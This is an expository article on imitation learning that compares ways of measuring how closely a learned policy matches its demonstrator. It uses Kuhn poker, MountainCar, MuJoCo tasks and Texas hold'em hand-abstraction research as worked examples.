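# Measuring how closely a learned policy matches its demonstrator in games with hidden information

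## Policies, demonstrators and hidden information

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task from records of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person, another program or a group of players. For example, a learner trained on a poker player's past hands bets, calls and folds in a way that looks like the player's, but someone still has to measure how closely the two match.

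*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) uses the IRC Poker Database, a collection of online games by strong amateurs and professionals, with over a million recorded decisions from two-player limit Texas hold'em. Players who fold do not show their cards, so the records never pair a fold with the hand behind it, and the learner could learn only from calls, raises and checks. Better records would not remove a second difficulty, which is that competent poker players randomise on purpose. They bet a worthless hand some of the time and give it up the rest of the time, so a single hand cannot show whether the learner has picked up the habit.

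### The vocabulary, in a three-card game

Real poker is far too large to work through on paper, so the usual substitute is a small game that Kuhn solved completely in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). The deck has three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King (J, Q, K). Two players each put in an ante of one chip and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which costs nothing, or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second either calls by matching the chip or folds and loses the ante. If the first player checks, the second can also check or can bet one chip, and after a bet the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip if both checked, or two chips if one bet and the other called.

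A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation a player can face. For example, one line of a policy for Kuhn poker might be "Holding a J, open with a bet one time in three." The demonstrator has a policy, even if nobody has written it down, and the learner's policy is an attempt to copy it. The demonstrator need not play well. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer "teacher" to the more common "expert" and apply it to anyone who provides information on how to act.

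Because a player cannot see the full position of the game, the situations in that definition are information sets. An *information set* is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen and done. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives an example in which the first player holds a Q, the second holds a J, and the first player bets. The second player sees only the J and the bet. The first player could also hold a K, so both positions belong to one information set, and the second player's policy has to treat them identically. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. Each offers two actions, so six probabilities describe a player's policy completely, but a policy for a full-size game cannot be described with so few numbers.

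The *reach probability* of an information set is the chance that play arrives there. The probability of reaching each position in the set is the product of the probabilities of the deal and of every action leading to it, and the reach probability is the sum of these products. Suppose the second player holds a Q and faces a bet from a first player who opens with a bet on every K and on one J in three. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the reach probability is 1/6 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1 = 2/9, and the K accounts for three quarters of it. If the first player never opens with a bet, the same information set has reach probability zero. If the demonstrators play each other this way, it is an *off-path situation*, which their records cannot contain.

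A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed policy. If the first player bets every K and never a J, the best response folds a Q to every bet. If the first player bets the J and the K equally often, calling with the Q wins two chips half the time and loses two the other half, which is better than folding and always losing the ante. Finding a best response therefore requires reach probabilities as well as the rules of the game. One of the programs for solving Kuhn poker in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gave the opponent's possible cards equal weight, regardless of what the betting had revealed about them, and stalled well short of a solution.

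An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies, one for each player, that are all best responses to each other, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

Kuhn found a family of equilibrium policies for the first player, each defined by a single number *a* between 0 and 1/3, and exactly one equilibrium policy for the second player.

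| Decision | J | Q | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | *a* | 0 | 3*a* |
| First player calls after a check and a bet | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Kuhn numbered the cards 1 to 3 and indexed the family by the probability of betting with the highest card, but the policies are the same. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) includes a numerical check at forty values of *a*, in which the players' possible gains from changing policy were zero within rounding error.

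These fractions keep the opponent indifferent between actions. Because the first player bets a K three times as often as a J, a second player who calls with a Q wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise. The average is a loss of one chip, the same as folding. The second player's fractions likewise make a first player holding a J lose one chip on average whether they bet or check, which is why *a* is free to vary.

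At any equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) gives a stronger result that matters for measurement. Against the equilibrium second player, the first player's average loss is exactly 1/18 with any policy that avoids plain mistakes (calling with a J, folding a K, opening with a bet on a Q), whether it bluffs with every J or with none.

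It does matter against an opponent who adapts. *Exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against a policy than in equilibrium play. A demonstrator who plays first with *a* = 1/3 bets every K, bluffs with one J in three and calls with two Qs in three. No opponent can win more than 1/18 of a chip per hand from this policy, which is the equilibrium amount, so its exploitability is zero. If the learner copies everything except the bluff, the second player's best response is to fold every Q to a bet. Averaged over the six deals, the learner then loses 1/9 of a chip per hand, so its exploitability is 1/9 − 1/18, or 1/18 of a chip per hand.

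This definition of exploitability is from *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018), which then adds the two players' values. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) averages them instead. Published exploitabilities for the same pair of policies can therefore differ by a factor of two.

### Two ways of learning from demonstrations

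*Behaviour cloning* trains the learner to give higher probability to the actions the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. In Kuhn poker, this only requires counting. If the demonstrator held a J at the start of 300 recorded hands and bet on 100 of them, the cloned policy bets a J one time in three. Larger games need a neural network (a trainable function with many adjustable parameters) that applies what it has learned to similar situations, since most situations appear in the records once or never. Training covers only situations the demonstrator reached, so a learner that makes a small mistake can reach a situation with few similar examples in the records, make a larger mistake there, and move even further from the recorded situations.

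The other approach starts from what the demonstrator seems to want. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal, and a policy can then train on that score. Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour, so the method needs some further principle for choosing among them. *Adversarial imitation* brings in a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the demonstrator's situation-action pairs from the learner's while the learner trains to fool it. In the version called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the discriminator's estimate that action *A* in situation *s* came from the demonstrator is

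D(*s*, *A*) = exp f(*s*, *A*) / (exp f(*s*, *A*) + π(*A* | *s*)),

where π is the learner's policy and f doubles as the inferred reward. When exp f equals the learner's own probability for the action, D is 1/2 and the discriminator is guessing.

This second approach had trouble with poker. Silue and colleagues trained a new program on the reward function it had inferred and played it against a program trained on ordinary winnings. The new program lost 693 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. When they added a behaviour-cloning term to the training and noise to the actions shown to the discriminator, a program trained on the resulting reward won 96 thousandths per hand. These results reflect the quality of the inferred reward, but they are weak evidence of closeness to the recorded players, who did not play in these matches.

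### Four things "the learner matches" can mean

Behaviour cloning fits the demonstrator's actions in the situations the demonstrator reached, while adversarial imitation fits the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) define an error for each of these and discuss two other quantities alongside them. The *value gap* is the difference between the demonstrator's average result and the learner's under the same conditions. The other quantity is the most that any single player could gain by abandoning the learned policies while everyone else keeps to them, which extends exploitability to games with any number of players. A claim that a learner matches its demonstrator can therefore be about its actions, the situations it visits, its results, or its resistance to opponents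 who change their play.

Kuhn poker is small enough that all four can be computed. The table below compares three learners with the first-player demonstrator who uses *a* = 1/3. The result column is for play against the equilibrium second player, and the last column is for play against a second player who best-responds to the learner.

| Learner | Same actions? | Same situations? | Average result | Result against a best response |
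|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy with *a* = 0 | No | No | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Copy that never bluffs with a J | All but one | No | −1/18 | −1/9 |
| Copy that never calls with a Q | All but one | Yes | −1/18 | −5/18 |

The learner in the first row is exactly as hard to beat as the demonstrator, even though it always checks a K where the demonstrator always bets. Comparing their actions would make it look like a poor copy. The learner in the last row visits every decision point exactly as often as the demonstrator does, because a hand ends whether the first player calls or folds. But a second player who notices the missing calls can bet every J and win five times as much as against the demonstrator. The average result is the same in every row, as Hoehn and colleagues' observation implies, and it would stay the same for far worse copies.

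Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game with three states in which the learners visit each state as often as the demonstrators do but take different actions. The demonstrators average a reward of 2/3 per step and the learners −1, so matching state frequencies does not guarantee similar results. If the actions also match closely, the results must be similar, because a small error in actions, or in the joint frequencies of states and actions, bounds the value gap, though the bound grows with the length of the game.

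No such ceiling exists in general for resistance to a changed opponent. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that a learner can exactly match the demonstrators' occupancy measure, which is how often they reach each state and take each action there, and still leave players with far more to gain by deviating than the demonstrators did. The deviation leads to states that the demonstrators never visited, so the learner had nothing to copy there.

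The same thing can happen in Kuhn poker. If the demonstrators are an equilibrium pair with *a* = 0, the first player never opens with a bet. A learner in the second seat can then copy every recorded decision and still have no data on how to answer an opening bet. If it folds to every such bet, even with a king, its actions, situations and results against the original first player still match the demonstrator's. But an opponent who opens every hand with a bet wins a chip each time, whereas the equilibrium second player would make any opponent lose at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. When *a* is strictly between 0 and 1/3, the demonstrators' play reaches all twelve information sets, and a learner that matched their action probabilities at every one would not have this gap.

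## Comparing policies by the states they visit

MountainCar is a standard test problem in which a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the right-hand hill directly. To get out, the car has to back up the left slope first to gain momentum. The actions are thrust left, thrust right and no thrust. The state consists of the car's position and velocity, so every state a policy can face can be plotted as a point on a graph of position against velocity.

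Silue and colleagues ran simpler tasks like this one alongside their poker experiment. They drew such a sheet for each of two inferred reward functions and coloured each point by the action with the highest reward. With plain adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, most of the sheet has the colour for "thrust right" and none of it has the colour for "no thrust". A program trained on that reward never learned to rock back and forth. After they added the behaviour-cloning term and the noise, each action had its own region, and a program trained on the new reward got out of the valley.

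These maps show reward functions rather than policies. The same kind of map for a policy colours each point by the policy's most probable action. The two maps are certain to agree only if training has reached the point where exp f equals the learner's probability for every action. Before that, the reward can be highest for one action while the policy usually takes another.

A second sheet shows where the policy goes, with a dot at every state it passes through over many episodes. In MountainCar, a successful run leaves a spiral that widens from the valley floor as the car gains speed. Much of the sheet stays empty, and if two policies differ only in states that neither reaches, the car behaves identically under both. The learner's dots can be laid over the demonstrator's to compare the two policies, and the rest of this section explains how to express that comparison as a number.

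### Counting visits

The crudest way is to rule a grid over both sheets and count. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, used this as a baseline. They cut each coordinate into ten equal bins, computed the share of visits p(*s*) that fell in each cell, and took

d = ½ Σ |p₁(*s*) − p₂(*s*)|,

which is 0 when two policies fill the cells in the same proportions and 1 when they share no cell. Two coordinates give a hundred cells, and a modest number of episodes will fill the ones that matter.

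The shares estimate the policy's occupancy measure. In the version that also records actions, the definition is

ρ(*s*, *A*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(the policy is in state *s* and takes action *A* at step *t*),

where the sum runs over all steps *t* = 0, 1, 2, … and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. For episodes of fixed length *T*, researchers often drop the discount and give each step a weight of 1/*T*.

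Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call the occupancy measure a policy's statistical "footprint", and it is an unusually informative one because the policy can be read back from it. If a car spends 3% of its steps in some state thrusting right, 1% there thrusting left and none coasting, its policy in that state is to thrust right three times in four. In general,

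π(*A* | *s*) = ρ(*s*, *A*) / Σ ρ(*s*, *B*), summed over all actions *B*.

The method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on the one-to-one link between policies and occupancy measures. If the learner's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's, their policies are also equal. Zhu and colleagues add that this holds only at states the policy visits.

Comparing actions directly can give misleading results, as Kanervisto and colleagues show with three small grid worlds. In the first, two policies differ at a doorway and hardly anywhere else, so their actions look nearly the same, but one policy never reaches the other side. In the second, the policies disagree only in cells that neither can reach, so comparing actions shows a large difference even though the policies behave identically. In the third, movement is so random that both policies wander aimlessly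 whatever actions they choose. Counting state visits gives a sensible result in all three.

### Moving one set of visits onto the other

The grid distance doesn't account for how far apart the dots are. If the learner's dots all fall one cell to the left of the demonstrator's, the distance is 1, the same as if they were on the far side of the valley. The *Wasserstein distance* fixes this by measuring how far the learner's dots would have to move to match the demonstrator's.

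The usual picture is of earth and holes. Each of the learner's *T* recorded points is a pile of earth of weight 1/*T*, and each of the demonstrator's *D* points is a hole of capacity 1/*D*. A plan assigns an amount θ(*i*, *j*) from pile *i* to hole *j*, so that every pile is used up and every hole is full. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W = min over θ of Σ θ(*i*, *j*) · d(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*),

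where d is the distance between two individual points. This d is called the ground cost, and somebody has to choose it.

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, illustrate the calculation with three learner states and three demonstrator states on a line. Positions that reproduce their totals are 12, 3 and 0 for the learner, in order of visit, and 13, 2 and 5 for the demonstrator. A greedy method sends each learner state to the nearest free demonstrator state as it arrives:

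| Learner state | Greedy partner | Cost | Optimal partner | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | | 5 |

The greedy method matches the second learner state to the closest available demonstrator state, leaving only a distant one for the third. Each point has weight 1/3, so the Wasserstein distance is 5/3 and the greedy estimate is 7/3. The greedy estimate can never be below the Wasserstein distance, because it is the average distance under one valid transport plan and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average under any valid plan.

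The Wasserstein distance can also be computed from functions of the state whose slope never exceeds 1. It is the largest amount by which any such function's average over the demonstrator's states exceeds its average over the learner's. In the example, the function g(*x*) = *x* gives this largest difference. Its average is 20/3 for the demonstrator and 15/3 for the learner, so the distance is again 5/3. Many imitation methods train a neural network to find the maximizing function, because searching over plans is slow. According to Zhu and colleagues, finding an exact plan takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of points.

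A common shortcut makes the calculation much faster by adding a term that favours spread-out transport plans. With this term, the distance from a set of points to itself is generally not zero, so even a perfect copy of the demonstrator appears to differ from it. Zhu and colleagues describe a correction that subtracts this self-distance, but note that much published work leaves it out.

### Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning

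Dadashi and colleagues used the greedy method because they wanted a training signal at every step, before the rest of the episode was known. The closer a step's greedy match, the higher the reward. When they measured the finished learner, they had whole episodes, so they computed the exact distance.

Their six tasks involved controlling bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from a two-jointed arm (Reacher) to a humanoid. The demonstrators were programs trained on each task's real reward. The learner got 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations, with only one step in twenty kept on every task except Reacher. For the ground cost, they joined the observation and the action into one list of numbers, divided each number by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, and took the Euclidean distance.

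The division matters in MountainCar because position runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity only from −0.07 to 0.07. Without this rescaling, a car racing left and a car racing right at the same spot would count as close neighbours. When Dadashi and colleagues removed the rescaling, task scores dropped significantly on every body except the single-legged Hopper.

With 11 demonstrations, the measured distance to the demonstrator fell during training for both their method and DAC, an adversarial method used for comparison. Their method ended closer than DAC on four of the six bodies, about level on HalfCheetah and further away on Reacher. Its advantage is partly expected, as they acknowledge, because it trains on an upper bound of the measured distance. The comparison with task scores is more informative. On HalfCheetah their learner scored higher than DAC but ended about equally far from the demonstrator,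 so a better score did not mean a closer copy. The score threshold for success can also be too lenient. Other researchers had treated the humanoid as solved at 5,000 points, which corresponds to standing. With a single demonstration, the humanoid trained by the new method ran and averaged over 7,000 points.

In one variation, they tried a simpler measure by giving the holes unlimited capacity, so that each learner state could go to its nearest demonstrator state no matter how many others had already gone there. Scores fell significantly on three bodies. Without a capacity limit, a learner can do well on the measure by staying near a few of the demonstrator's states and never visiting the others.

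Later work has used optimal transport only for measurement. For example, *ARMADA* (2025), a system for robots that share control with a human, detects failures using an index of how closely a robot's current run matches a demonstration.

### What adversarial imitation minimises

Adversarial imitation compares the same two footprints but never asks how far apart two states are. If p and q are the demonstrator's and learner's shares of visits to a state-action pair, the discriminator's best possible estimate that the pair came from the demonstrator is p / (p + q). Ho and Ermon showed that training against such a discriminator minimises, apart from a term that rewards randomness, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. This is built from the more familiar *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

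KL(p, q) = Σ p(*x*) log (p(*x*) / q(*x*)),

by taking the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, and then averaging the results.

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, use a driving example that shows how much the choice matters. A demonstrator passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Suppose both routes run one metre from the trunk, and compare a learner that always goes left with one that splits the difference and hits the tree:

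| Learner | KL(demonstrator, learner) | KL(learner, demonstrator) | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes on the left | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1 metre |
| Drives into the tree | infinite | infinite | 0.69 | 1 metre |

The first column is infinite for any learner that never goes right, even if it drives sensibly otherwise. A learner can avoid this by spreading its probability over both routes and everything between them, including the tree. Ke and colleagues found that methods based on this divergence, or on Jensen–Shannon, tend to produce such learners when the policy is too simple to represent two separate routes. They prefer the second column, which penalizes a learner less for dropping one of the demonstrator's habits. That preference is reasonable for driving round a tree, but it would be a poor choice for copying a poker player who bluffs one time in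 three.

The Jensen–Shannon column gives the two learners different values, but 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) is its maximum. A learner that drove into a lake fifty metres away would also get 0.69, because the divergence reaches its maximum once a discriminator can always distinguish the learner's states from the demonstrator's. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is normal early in training, when information about how to improve is most useful. The Wasserstein distance for the learner in the lake would be about fifty metres, but this measure rates the safe driver and the crash as equally close to the demonstrator, because Euclidean distance does not account for trees.

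All of these divergences pool the steps of an episode and ignore their order. Ke and colleagues would ideally compare the probabilities that two policies assign to whole episodes, a *trajectory divergence*, but the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length. They prove that the pooled divergence is never larger than the trajectory divergence. A large pooled divergence therefore guarantees a large trajectory divergence, but the trajectory divergence can also be large when the pooled one is small. For example, the pooled divergence is zero between a driver who alternates left and right on successive laps and one who tosses a coin each lap, even though their sequences of turns differ.

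### Summarising visits with a mixture model

A grid with ten bins per state coordinate has 100 cells for MountainCar, which has two coordinates, and 10²⁴ for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot with 24. Kanervisto and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried the grid on BipedalWalker with 64 gigabytes available. They instead described the visited states with a few dozen overlapping Gaussian distributions, a technique borrowed from software that recognises speakers by voice.

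They first pool the states visited by all the policies under comparison and fit a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of *K* bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre, a shape and a weight. Then they adapt the centres to each policy in turn. If *n* of a policy's states belong to a cloud (a state between two clouds counts partly towards each), the cloud's centre moves a fraction *n* / (*n* + *r*) of the way towards the average of those states, where *r* is a constant that controls how much evidence a move requires. With *r* = 10 and 30 states, the centre moves three quarters of the way. With no states it stays put. The list of adapted centres is the policy's "supervector", and the distance between two policies is

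½ Σ *wₖ* (*μₖ* − *νₖ*)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (*μₖ* − *νₖ*),

summed over the clouds, where *μₖ* and *νₖ* are the two policies' centres for cloud *k*, *wₖ* is its weight and Σₖ describes its shape. In words, it is the squared distance between matching centres, measured relative to the width of the cloud.

They tested this on five control tasks, saving a hundred snapshots of each program during training and measuring the distances between them. With 64 clouds, the results were stable between batches of episodes even when the batches were small, whereas a single bell curve or a discriminator needed many more episodes. The grid also did well on the tasks where it fitted in memory. When they trained learners by behaviour cloning, the distance to the demonstrator fell during training, but more slowly as the learner's performance approached the demonstrator's.

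The distance can fail to reflect differences in how much time policies spend in each region, because only the centres adapt to each policy and the weights are common to all. If two policies visit the same two well-separated regions, but one spends 90% of its time in the first and the other spends 90% in the second, then with enough data both sets of centres settle in the same places and the distance is near zero. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the weights could be adapted too, but then their distance formula no longer applies.

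### Learning the distance itself

*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that Euclidean distance ignores whether one state can be reached from another. In its example, one learner state is close to a demonstrator state but has no path to it, while another is further away but does have a path. Euclidean distance wrongly ranks the first as the better match. Methods that search for the best function of limited slope are especially prone to this error, because the standard ways of limiting a neural network's slope implicitly assume Euclidean distance.

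They fix this by changing the coordinates. Before imitation starts, they collect 10,000 pairs of successive states from a program acting at random, about 1% of the data used later. They use these pairs to train a network to predict how often a policy heading for some goal would pass through one state after starting from another. Part of this network converts each state into a new list of numbers, and states with similar futures get similar lists. The ground cost is the Euclidean distance between these lists. Dadashi and colleagues had done something comparable for a simulated hand opening a door, where the raw states were images and a distance between pixels would have meant very little.

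The learner saw one demonstration, without the actions. The scores below are on a scale where the demonstrators themselves average about 106 across the four MuJoCo bodies:

| Task | Learned distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Four MuJoCo bodies, average | 99.1 | 74.4 |
| Hopper alone | 108.8 | 108.3 |
| Ant alone | 90.5 | 40.7 |
| Medium maze, usual start | 144.6 | 117.9 |
| Medium maze, start slightly shifted | 143.4 | −17.0 |

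The maze with a shifted start is the most informative row, because straight-line distance is misleading where there are walls. Hopper hardly benefits, and it was also the only body that did no worse without the rescaling in the 2020 experiments. A learned distance does not always help. When Yang and colleagues added theirs to an older Wasserstein method, WDAIL, the average score fell from 89.9 to 53.0. These task scores make it plausible that the new distance measures similarity better, but nobody measured whether the states the learners visited ended up closer to the demonstrator's.

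### What the comparison depends on

The first requirement is coordinates in which nearby states call for similar behaviour. Position and velocity meet this requirement once scaled, and the mazes show that a learned distance can sometimes meet it where the raw coordinates do not. Yang and colleagues' theoretical argument for their learned distance assumes that actions have nearly predictable effects. When they added heavy noise to the actions, the average score on the four bodies fell by about half, though the noise also makes the tasks harder.

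The records also have to cover the states that matter. Ho and Ermon warn that in a large environment, most of the demonstrator's measured occupancies are exactly zero because the sample is finite, so a learner that matched them exactly would have to avoid every state missing from the records. Transport and mixture models avoid this problem by using nearby states in place of missing ones, which again requires a sensible distance between states.

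Inferring a policy from the states it visits also requires the recorded state to include everything the demonstrator reacted to. Suppose the driver at the tree chooses a side based on oncoming traffic, but the records contain only the car's own position. A learner that chooses by coin toss can visit each position exactly as often as the driver did and still collide head-on with another car.

Finally, both policies have to face the same environment. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) limits the one-to-one link between policies and occupancy measures to a single environment, and Kanervisto and colleagues list the same restriction for their supervectors. In a game, the other players are part of the environment. For example, the first player in Kuhn poker with *a* = 0 always opens with a check. This player has to decide whether to call a bet in 4/9 of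 hands against the equilibrium second player, but never against a second player who doesn't bet. A perfect copy of the first player would therefore seem to differ from the original if the two were tested against these different opponents.

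## Why comparing states fails when information is hidden

Texas hold'em gives each player two private cards and adds up to five public cards shared by both players. Players bet in four rounds: before any public cards appear (preflop), then after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). A player's information set consists of their private cards, the public cards and the bets so far. Comparing policies by information set, as one would compare points on a plot of position against velocity, has problems meeting every requirement, starting with coverage.

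### How many situations there are

In the limit game every bet has a fixed size, and the cards have no effect on which bets are available. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, could therefore count the information sets round by round, multiplying the card combinations one player can see by the betting sequences that lead to a decision. The total is 319,365,922,522,608, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁴. Many of these differ only in the names of the suits. Before the flop, for example, A♠K♠ and A♥K♥ are the same hand for every practical purpose. Merging such cases leaves about 1.4 × 10¹³:

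| Round | Card combinations | Betting sequences | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | 169 | 8 | 1,352 |
| Flop | 1,286,792 | 70 | 9.0 × 10⁷ |
| Turn | 55,190,538 | 630 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| River | 2,428,287,420 | 5,670 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The records that Silue and colleagues used contain just over a million decisions. Even if each decision fell in a different information set, they would cover only about one in 14 million information sets. From the flop on, almost every information set occurs once or never. Before the flop there are only 1,352. If a quarter of the decisions were made then, each of those sets would occur about 185 times on average, which is enough to estimate how often a player raises.

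The grid distance fails even for a perfect copy, because two samples of the same player's decisions rarely share a cell. Suppose we split one player's records into two halves of 100,000 river decisions each and compare them. Suppose also that the grid ignores the betting, which makes matches more likely, and has one cell for each of the 2.4 billion card combinations. If all combinations are about equally likely to reach the river, only about four pairs of decisions, one from each half, will share a cell. The distance between the halves will be above 0.999, where 1 means no overlap, and a terrible learner would score about the same.

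### Cards have no coordinates

A missing state matters little in MountainCar because its neighbours can stand in for it, but it is much harder to say which poker hands are neighbours. Suppose a player holds 9♥8♥ and the first four public cards are Q♥ 7♥ 2♣ K♠. If the river card is the 3♥, the player has a flush (five cards of one suit) and will usually want to bet. If it is the 3♦, the player does not even have a pair and should usually give up or bluff. Any encoding that simply lists the cards places these two situations close together, because six of the seven cards are identical and the seventh has the same rank.

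Swapping hearts and spades throughout the first situation changes six of the seven cards but does not change the right way to play.

Betting sequences are also hard to compare. Betting first and getting called can leave as many chips in the pot as checking and then calling a bet, but most players choose these two sequences with different hands.

### Distances built from future strength

Poker researchers do have distances between hands, but they developed them to make equilibria practical to compute. The standard method keeps two numbers for every action at every information set, and in 2013 Johanson put the memory this would take for limit hold'em at 523 terabytes. Researchers therefore used distances to group similar hands, then computed a policy that played every hand in a group the same way.

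Comparing poker hands by their average strength leaves out how much their final strength can vary. Once all the public cards are out, a hand's strength is its chance of beating a random opposing hand. Earlier in the game, one can average this over the public cards still to come. Suppose final strength can only be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. One hand always ends at 0.5. Another needs one more heart for a flush, and ends at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 the other half. Both average 0.5, but only a player with the second hand will know by the end whether to bet or fold.

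*Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013) compares the whole distributions with the *earth mover's distance*, also called the Wasserstein distance. To turn the first hand's distribution into the second's, half of the probability has to move down by 0.4 and the other half up by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. Because the strengths lie on a single line, the distance can also be calculated without searching for the shortest way to move the probability. The calculation uses a running total of the difference in probability between the hands, taken across the five values from lowest to highest. The absolute values of this total are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2. Multiplying by the 0.2 between neighbouring values gives 0.4 again.

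A third hand that ends at 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability is only 0.2 from the first. Euclidean distance between the lists of probabilities and the grid distance would both put the second and third hands equally far from the first.

The table below applies this to real starting hands by giving the distance from T♠J♠ (the ten and jack of spades) to three others. Each column has its own scale. For the last column, Johanson and colleagues sorted the opponent's possible starting hands into eight groups, computed each hand's chance of winning against each group, and took the Euclidean distance between the lists of eight numbers.

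| From T♠J♠ to | Difference in average strength | Earth mover's distance | Distance by opponent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4♠4♥ | 0.005 | 6.212 | 0.095 |
| 6♠6♥ | 0.058 | 6.462 | 0.117 |
| Q♠K♠ | 0.059 | 3.103 | 0.098 |

T♠J♠ and a pair of fours have almost the same average strength. By earth mover's distance, T♠J♠ is closest to Q♠K♠, because both usually finish either strong or weak, while the small pairs tend to finish near their average. By the measure in the last column, the fours are again closest, though narrowly. All three measures are reasonable, and the rules of poker do not determine which one to use.

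### Testing the groupings

Johanson and colleagues built twelve groupings of nearly equal size, computed an equilibrium policy within each, and had every pair of the resulting programs play ten million hands. The overall winner used earth mover's distance in the first three rounds and the opponent groups on the river. It beat all eleven others, winning an average of 21.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand. An otherwise identical program that sorted its early hands by average strength and average squared strength won 7.3.

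Both of these programs discarded a hand's earlier group when a new card came, which freed memory for finer groups. Among programs that kept the earlier groups, switching to earth mover's distance helped much less, reducing the average loss from 7.7 to 5.3.

The usual way to predict such match results from the grouping alone was to measure the exploitability of the equilibrium policy computed within the grouping, and it worked badly. The tournament winner and its counterpart with a memory were nearly tied at 282.4 and 282.9, although the winner took 24.8 per hand from the other. A newer algorithm finds the least exploitable policy that a grouping can express. On that measure the two scored 64.8 and 84.0, and the three least exploitable programs were the three best in the matches, in the same order. The agreement was weaker further down the ranking, where the counterpart with a memory came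 fourth by exploitability but lost to all six forgetful programs.

The quantity that predicted play was a kind of exploitability, which also helped to evaluate the hand distances, among other things. The results are fairly good evidence that earth mover's distance identifies hands that a strong player can safely treat alike, but they don't show whether a particular demonstrator does so. For example, a demonstrator might always raise with a seven and a two for luck. An accurate copy of their policy should include that habit, but no distance based on hand strength will find another hand that is a good guide to how they play this one.

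### What the hand distances leave out

These distances compare cards, so they don't reduce the number of betting sequences. The winning program above had only 9,000 groups of hands on the river, but each group can occur with any of 5,670 betting sequences, and the whole grouped game still has over 57 million information sets. A million recorded decisions would cover at most one in 57 of them.

Strength against a random hand is also less meaningful by the river, because an opponent who has raised three times is unlikely to hold a random hand. The eight opponent groups help, but using them still requires an estimate of how likely each group is, which depends on how the opponent plays. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, states more generally that states in games with hidden information have no well-defined values. For example, the same cards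 after the same bets are worth more against an opponent who bluffs a lot.

Two hands with the same distribution of final strength can differ in when they improve. One may become strong or weak on the next card, and the other only on the last. *Potential-Aware Imperfect-Recall Abstraction with Earth Mover's Distance in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2014) extended the distance to include strength in every remaining round, which improved play in no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus, the programs that beat professional players, all used this version.

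Grouping hands only by their possible future outcomes ignores the past. One hand may have been ahead since the flop, while another moved ahead on the river. Their strength from here on can be identical, but an opponent's call on the flop means something different in each case. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods based only on future outcomes cannot separate such hands, however many groups they allow, and that separating them leads to stronger policies.

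That finer grouping has a fixed number of groups and no measure of how similar two groups are. *KrwEmd* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds such a measure. It describes each hand by its winning chances in the current and earlier rounds, then compares these descriptions using earth mover's distance. The descriptions keep about 90% of the distinctions, and in a small version of hold'em the method produced better play than the Ganzfried and Sandholm distance with the same number of groups.

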